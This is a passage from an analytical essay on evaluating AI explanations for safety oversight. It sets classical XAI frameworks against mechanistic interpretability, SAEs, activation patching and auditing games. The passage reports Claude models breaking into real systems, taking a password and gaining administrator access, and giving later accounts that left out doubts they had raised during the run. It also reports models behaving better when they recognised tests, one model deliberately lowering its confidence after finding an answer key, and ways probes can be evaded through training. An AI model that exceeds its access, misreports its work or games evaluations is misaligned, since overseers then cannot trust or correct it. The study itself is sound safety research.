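| Executors | Senior staff who set the lending rules | No person; the model chose its own actions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | The developer and others whom the actions affected |
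| Data-subjects | Earlier borrowers | People whose personal data was in the training text |
| Examiners | Financial regulators or an ombudsman | AISI and Anthropic's alignment researchers |

Tomsett and colleagues assume that every system has an executor, and they allow for machines taking over people's roles. But they expect the executor to receive explanations, while here the executor's own behavior needs explaining. If the loan applicant complains, an ombudsman can question senior staff about the lending rules. But nobody at AISI or Anthropic decided to create the fake accounts, so investigators have to get the reasons from the model.

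Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured. In one case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it a duplicate network address. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model then tried eight times to leave the exercise, without success. It then found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation, took a password from it and gained administrator access.

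The investigators could compare what the model wrote during the run with what it answered later. During the run, it considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, clustered around one point. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise. The other 21% accepted that the machine was real but treated it as belonging to the challenge. It never answered that the owner was probably an outsider. These results are compatible, because a model can raise a possibility and reject it. But someone who had only the later answers would not learn that the possibility had come up.

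Tomsett and colleagues foresaw this problem. They write that an explanation produced for an investigation should be identical to the one the system would have given at the time, and that this may take a lot of resources if the model keeps changing. Recorded activations would partly solve the problem, since nobody would need to query the model. This is one reason Lindsey wants interpretability researchers to help with forensic investigations and finding root causes. Lindsey also wants "legible public communication" about misaligned behaviour, which makes the public another audience for explanations.

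*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* discusses an earlier investigation that gives some idea of what internals can contribute, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Anthropic's researchers used an SAE and found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. The model became more aggressive when they suppressed the features for security risks and unsafe code, although one might have expected the security-risk features to help produce the hacking. It had apparently been using the suppressed features in thoughts like "this is risky, so I shouldn't".

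### Does the recipient have to understand?

Sorting explanations by audience makes sense if an explanation succeeds when its recipient understands it, but the suppressed features show that understanding is not enough. Anyone can understand the label "security risk", and the label may have been right, but a person who relied on it to choose a safety measure would have made the model more dangerous. The researchers learned the features' effects by intervening on them.

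Understanding may not be necessary either, because a machine is often the first reader when the purpose is safety. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 760 working years to review them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

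AI systems also work directly on model internals. They label features and neurons, and auditing agents use natural language autoencoders. Anthropic runs monitors on activations turned into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet trust these monitors as a main defence. A busy service produces far more activations than anyone could read about, so people will never read most of the descriptions and will see only the alarms the monitors raise.

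Definitions of interpretability differ on whether an explanation that only a machine can check counts as an explanation. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition it does not, since no human understands it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* also excludes it, using "XAI" only for human-centred work designed for end users to comprehend. Tomsett and colleagues are more permissive, defining interpretability by what an "agent" can learn and use. They cite a proposal by Amit Dhurandhar and others that measures interpretability by performance on a task, which either a person or a machine may perform. On that view, a description of activations explains something to a monitor if the monitor detects more bad behaviour with it than without it.

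The permissive definition seems better to me for a monitor because one can test whether it holds, but it doesn't explain why people should rely on the machine. For proofs too long to read, mathematicians use a proof checker, a program that applies a few known rules to every line. They can satisfy themselves that the rules are sound without following the proof. An AI that reads activations, however, is another large network, and nobody knows in detail how it reaches its verdicts. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh warns that a model trained to describe activations can hallucinate the cognition that someone wants to monitor.

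This matters less when the machine reports a fault. People can read four transcripts, confirm that the model broke into a real system and notify the owners. But they can only check by sampling whether the machine is right that the other transcripts contain nothing as serious. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August. The transcripts came from Claude models, and the reviewer was a Claude model too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out the obvious weakness of asking a copy of a model whether the model is plotting, but adds that a different model may understand the first one less well.

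Outside investigators are a partial remedy. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts only eight weeks, so METR will presumably also need machines to do much of the reading, and some of those tools may not be independent of Anthropic.

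### A model that recognises the test

XAI also mostly assumes that examining a model does not change how it behaves. People may try to game the bank's network, but it computes the same result whether an applicant or an auditor fills in the form, and does not adjust its output to pass an audit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known evidence that this can fail for language models. The steering experiment that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts was a way to find out whether the model's recognition of tests accounted for its perfect score on them. The method, in outline, goes like this:

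1. Take two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, and record the model's activations on each.
2. Subtract one list of activations from the other. The difference, *v*, points roughly in the direction of "this is a test".
3. Run the alignment tests again. While the model works, replace each activation *h* at the chosen place with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength.
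4. Compare the rate of misaligned behaviour with and without the subtraction.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the ordinary one. Their difference, *v*, is (2, 0). If the model's activation during a test is (2.5, 4), subtracting *v* leaves (0.5, 4). This makes the signal for being tested much weaker and leaves the second number, which represents something else, unchanged. The separation is less clean in a real model. For example, if the test prompt is also more formal than the ordinary one, *v* will contain some formality.

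With the subtraction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The tests and the model's parameters were the same, so the change must come from the altered activations. The straightforward reading is that Sonnet 4.5 had been behaving better because it recognised the tests.

How much misbehaviour the 8% leaves hidden depends on how much recognition remained. Assume that the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *m*. If it still recognises a share *r* of the tests after the subtraction, the researchers will observe

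*m* × (1 − *r*) = 8%

If no recognition is left, *m* is 8%. If the model still recognises half the tests, *m* is 16%, and if it recognises three quarters, *m* is 32%. The 8% could also be too high, because subtracting a vector may disturb a model enough that it misbehaves for reasons unrelated to tests. One check is to subtract an unrelated vector of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

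Written reasoning provides similar evidence. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the reasoning of models that often wrote that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed those remarks and fewer when they added such remarks. However, reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, descriptions of the model's activations indicated recognition in more than 5% of cases, but in most of the 16 the model hardly ever mentioned it.

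A probe indicated that Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested in 8% to 17% of the tests Anthropic checked for such recognition. When researchers suppressed the recognition, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from a system prompt and to help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. That could mean that its good behaviour there was genuine, or that the suppression had left most of the recognition in place. Anthropic also made the tests less obvious, which *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes as the definitive solution.

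Another case from Mythos Preview looks even less like indifference. The model accidentally found an answer key during a test. An AI trained to describe the model's activations reported that too much confidence would "look suspicious", and the model gave the correct answer with low confidence. The description alone would be weak evidence because such tools invent things, but it fits what the model did.

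A model may detect something in its prompt, but it cannot detect during a run that its activations are being read, because copying numbers out of a computer does not change the calculation. Developers can lose this advantage by training the model on the results. If they penalise a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, training may remove the dishonesty or move the same information to a direction the probe does not cover, and in either case the probe stops detecting it. Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as after release, so developers will have to decide which readings to keep out of the training signal.

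### Are overseers one more stakeholder group?

An XAI researcher could reply that none of this needs a new category. In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues named safety-testing as a job for examiners and concluded that examiners need both explanations of outputs and access to a system's internal workings. The banks in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews also already had overseers, since regulations required an internal audit of every model the banks deployed. These audits included checks on whether small changes to the inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output. Other data scientists wanted a simple kind of monitoring that would alert them when the data reaching a model drifted from its training data.

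On this view, overseers differ from loan applicants just as any stakeholders differ from one another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) groups regulators and auditors with other outsiders whose demand for formality and accountability may conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want. Even a product that detects when it is being tested has a precedent, since Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

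I think the reply is right about the list of recipients, since a scheme with six roles can include a safety examiner as an examiner. The Volkswagen case is a weaker precedent than it seems, because engineers had written that software and could be made to explain it, whereas nobody wrote Sonnet 4.5's reaction to tests. Stakeholder researchers mainly study what each group wants and how to provide it, which works when the difficulty lies with the recipient, as with an applicant who can't read a table of weights.

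AISI and Anthropic are both expert examiners, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they still disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, or the newer models could be recognising the evaluation. Resolving the disagreement requires evidence that distinguishes between these possibilities, which making an explanation simpler or more technical to suit its audience would not provide.

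## How an explanation is tested

An explanation can be easy to understand, suit its audience and still be wrong about the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to check explanations by experiment. They described three kinds of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how closely the task resembles real use.

### People, tasks and proxies

An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on a real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients using a model's explanations while researchers count the errors the doctors catch. The doctors can do a shorter or partial version of the task, but they must be real experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much human-written explanations would help with the same task.

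A human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simplified version of the real task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

A functionally grounded evaluation tests explanations without experiments on people. Researchers pick a formal measure, such as how few weights a linear model has, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and show that their method scores better on that measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure used. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

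Mechanistic interpretability has a rough counterpart of each:

| Kind of evaluation | In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme | In mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formal proxy | Sparsity and reconstruction error of an SAE |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people; a simplified task | A language model predicts a neuron's activations from its label |
| Application-grounded | Experts; a real task | Investigators search a model for a motive that other researchers planted |

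The last two matches are loose. A machine has taken the participants' place in one, and in the other somebody already knows the answer.

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Researchers usually report how well an SAE reproduces a network's activations at a given sparsity. The common measure is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²)

where *x* is an activation and *x̂* is its reconstruction. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

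Rare features hardly affect the fraction of variance that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains. Suppose one feature is active on 10% of tokens and another, at right angles to it, on 0.01%, both with strength 1. An SAE that reproduces the common feature perfectly and never learns the rare one still explains 99.9% of the variance.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with those a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each design had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But one design recovered 43% of the true features,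 while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

Features in the artificial data occurred independently, unlike real features, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The experiment is a stronger objection to judging SAEs by reconstruction than to SAEs themselves. Researchers have used reconstruction as a proxy without the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for, and the first attempts to validate it were discouraging. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which summarizes experiments on practical tasks, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on those tasks.

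### Predicting a neuron from its label

The machine version of forward simulation dates from 2023, when OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes an automated procedure, which for each neuron goes like this:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
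2. Given only the label and some text, GPT-4 predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score depends on how closely the predicted activations follow the real ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "Our queen wore a crown" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. Given the label "queens", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label doesn't explain the activation on "crown". A high score therefore means that a label captures the neuron's strongest activations, but it can leave weaker ones unexplained.

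More than 1,000 neurons had GPT-4 labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a good label describes only a correlation. The 2023 paper *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels more strictly. It checked whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that fit its label, and whether the neuron carries the labelled concept's influence on the output. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

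Simulating every activation is expensive, so later researchers made the task easier. A judge, also a language model, reads a label and decides which of several new passages activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The test remains standard, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it on 100 random neurons with 20 passages each. Half of the passages activate the neuron, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge was right 87% of the time for the paper's sparse model and 57% for a small dense one.

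The paper defends the score by citing evidence that it agrees closely with people's assessments. This is the kind of validation Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted, but it only tests whether a label describes when a neuron is active. Averages can also mislead. Suppose 990 of an SAE's 1,000 features have clear labels, and the other 10 account for half of all activity. A random sample of features will look almost perfectly interpretable, even though half of the activity is unexplained. Google DeepMind's team therefore tried giving more weight to features that are active more often.

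### Explanations of random networks

When researchers still judged saliency maps largely by eye, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed testing them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and drawing the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird photograph matches the trained network's, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned.

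Plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every layer was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network.

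Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results, which a two-pixel example can explain. Suppose a black background pixel has the value 0 and a white pen-stroke pixel has the value 1. Trained weights of 5 and 0.3 give the map (0, 0.3), and random weights of −2 and −0.7 give (0, −0.7). If the signs are ignored, both maps highlight the pen stroke, because the background is zero whatever the weights are.

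Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. If a saliency map looks the same for such a network as for one trained normally, it does not explain how images relate to their correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

The later *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. So failing the original check does not prove that a method is useless. However, a user still cannot tell from a single map whether it depends on the network's training. Researchers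 continue to apply the check to new image classifiers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the original check to SAEs seven years later, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A Llama model labelled 100 features from each SAE and then used the labels to predict where the features were active. For the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

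The control suggests that an SAE can learn to detect individual words even in a random network, because the network still gives the same word the same starting numbers every time. In one network with random layers, one feature responded to "tasks" and another to "small". Such features are easy to label correctly, but the labels describe the text more than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference between SAE features in trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but not in random models. The average label score did not show this difference. A score like 87% is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same architecture with random weights.

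Korznikov and colleagues randomised the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and left the language model unchanged. In their most successful version, each feature began with a random direction and had to stay close to it during training. Labels for these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

This comparison is less damaging than it looks because the rule left room for a good deal of learning. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. Fixing the directions completely reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Learned directions therefore matter, but the label score is a poor measure of how much.

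### Swapping activations between two prompts

None of these scores shows whether the part of a network identified in an explanation causes the behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention causality as something people want from a model, but their scheme has no separate category for causal tests. In forward simulation, a person could predict every output correctly using an explanation that is wrong about every intermediate step.

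Mechanistic researchers test causes by intervening, and one of their main techniques is activation patching. To find out which neurons make a model behave better when it recognises a test, they could proceed like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in whether the situation looks like a test.
2. Run the model on both and save its activations.
3. Run it on the ordinary prompt again, but replace one neuron's activation with the value saved from the test prompt.
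4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the test prompt.
5. Repeat with the other neurons.

In a toy model with three neurons, *A*, *B* and *C*, the score for good behaviour is 3*A* + 2*C* − 4, so neuron *B* has no influence on it.

| Run | *A* | *B* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Ordinary prompt, *A* patched | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
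| Ordinary prompt, *B* patched | 0 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Ordinary prompt, *C* patched | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The two prompts differ by 8 points. Patching *A* recovers 6 of them (75%), patching *C* recovers 2 (25%), and patching *B* recovers none. Yet all three neurons distinguish the prompts perfectly, so a probe on any of them would detect the test without error, and the label "this is a test" would get a perfect score.

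The result can depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the good behaviour, so that the score is the larger of their activations. Both are 1 on the test prompt and 0 on the ordinary one. Copying one neuron's activation from the test prompt into the ordinary run raises the score from 0 to 1, which makes that neuron look entirely responsible. Copying its activation from the ordinary prompt into the test run changes nothing, because the other neuron is still 1. A researcher who ran only the second experiment, on each neuron in turn, would wrongly dismiss both.

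Researchers can patch features as well as neurons, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A good edit should also change nothing else. On the RAVEL benchmark, an edit scores well if it changes a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose directions had to stay near random ones scored 0.73 on this benchmark, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. People can evidently control a model through features that are not the model's own units.

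A patch can even change the output through a pathway that the model never uses. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 on test prompts and 0 on others, but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, though the output would follow it if it changed. Patching the diagonal between them from a test prompt into an ordinary one, as if it were a single feature, moves the ordinary prompt's activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output from 0 to 0.5. This effect comes entirely from the second activation, which never changes on real prompts, so the experiment can appear to have found the cause of the behaviour when it has not.

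*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over results of this kind. Critics said that such interventions can misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied in part that the explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but an examiner who wants to know why the unpatched model behaves well needs to find the pathway it actually uses.

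### 85 circuits in one small network

Even if a circuit passes its tests perfectly, other circuits may pass them too. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error.

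They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, a circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its activations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement them. In a test similar to patching, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

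Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to do several tasks reduced the number but still left more than one. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Having several incompatible explanations may not be a problem if all of them are useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two explanations that are right about all four always agree. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so two circuits could agree on every prompt in the test set and differ on a prompt that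 triggers harmful behaviour.

A sensible response is to look for prompts or interventions on which the competing explanations disagree. Choosing the simplest circuit will not resolve the disagreement, because sparsity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Researchers still don't know how bad the problem is in large models, where nobody can list all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size.

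### Searching for a planted motive

An auditing game tests whether explanations help with a task close to their practical use. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a concealed aim of exploiting reward models' supposed biases. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and used SAEs, conversations that probed the model, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Auditors with natural language autoencoders later looked for the same aim in another model.

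The result does not show that the SAEs were necessary, because searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative. Marks took this as evidence that fewer tasks need interpretability than it had seemed. But outside auditors often cannot use this method because they have no access to the training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark with an AI agent as the investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They trained each into a Llama model in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and combined each way with two methods of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each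 set of tools, and won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tools had another language model write many varied prompts for the model under study, and the best of them raised the rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped only with some of the easier models, and they made the agent slightly worse on average where the training against confession was stronger. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have.

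SAEs did help in some cases. In one set of runs, the agent detected the target model's opposition to AI regulation once in 16 attempts without an SAE and eight times with one, because it used features for regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But it succeeded 15 times out of 16 when another model wrote varied openings for the target's replies.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model.

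A more lasting limitation of the benchmark is that all 56 models have a hidden behaviour to find, and the agent isn't penalised for giving nine wrong answers along with a correct one. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden behaviour, and a tool that leads it to report one falsely would do more harm than wasting time. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that arise diffusely.

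### When a simple probe does better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a practical task that can be defined without reference to interpretability. The requests included some disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers hoped that a detector using a few SAE features would rely on the concept of harm rather than on accidental clues in the training examples, and would therefore cope better with new jailbreaks.

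The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts to a Gemma model and tested on 3,850 prompts of different kinds. Some test prompts used jailbreaks that were absent from the training prompts. Others contained alarming text in a harmless request, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a detector did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed about half the gap.

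Marks objected that this does not test whether SAEs represent a model's concepts well. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a detector that depends on only a few concepts may not generalise better. Another reader argued that "harmful" is a human category, and the model's nearest concept may be slightly different. An SAE that found the model's own concept would then do worse on the researchers' labels but might better predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

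These objections are reasonable, but they don't apply to one result. A linear probe also did worse on new prompts when the researchers trained it on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The reconstructions had apparently lost information about harm, regardless of which concepts the SAE was supposed to find.

SAEs had one success in the study, exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a detector could have learned by mistake. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found these differences by other means. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at identifying misleading correlations and poor data. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of SAE research because of several such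 results, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Are proxy tasks real tasks?

Work like this led DeepMind's team to judge its methods by proxy tasks, which is in some ways a return to application-grounded evaluation. The researchers name a practical goal, compare their method with the best simple alternative, and accept the result even if their method does worse. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly insisted that the evaluation should match the claim.

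Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" to mean a formal measure that replaces people and their tasks, whereas DeepMind's proxy tasks are practical problems that stand in for harder ones. DeepMind's tasks are closer to real use than explained variance is, but many don't involve a person reading an explanation and using it to make a decision. The linear probe, for example, caught harmful requests without anyone learning how the model represents harm. Marks would not count the probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier. Such a task can show that a detector works and that an explanation was unnecessary, but it cannot show that an explanation is correct.

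Auditing games come closer to real use, because the investigator has to turn evidence into a statement about the model. But the organisers of a game know the answer, and nobody knows it when a company audits a new model before release. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the three kinds of evaluation to inform each other, so that a method's score on a proxy would reflect its performance in real settings. That link can fail. In AuditBench, tools that revealed useful evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent doing the audit. It is harder to establish whether success in the game carries over to real audits.

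The best evidence would come from real faults that investigators can confirm independently. For example, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to mistranslated training examples. Nobody had planted this problem, and researchers could confirm it by checking the examples. This is much closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. But it was one success, and to know how far to trust the method, researchers would also have to count the investigations in which it didn't help.
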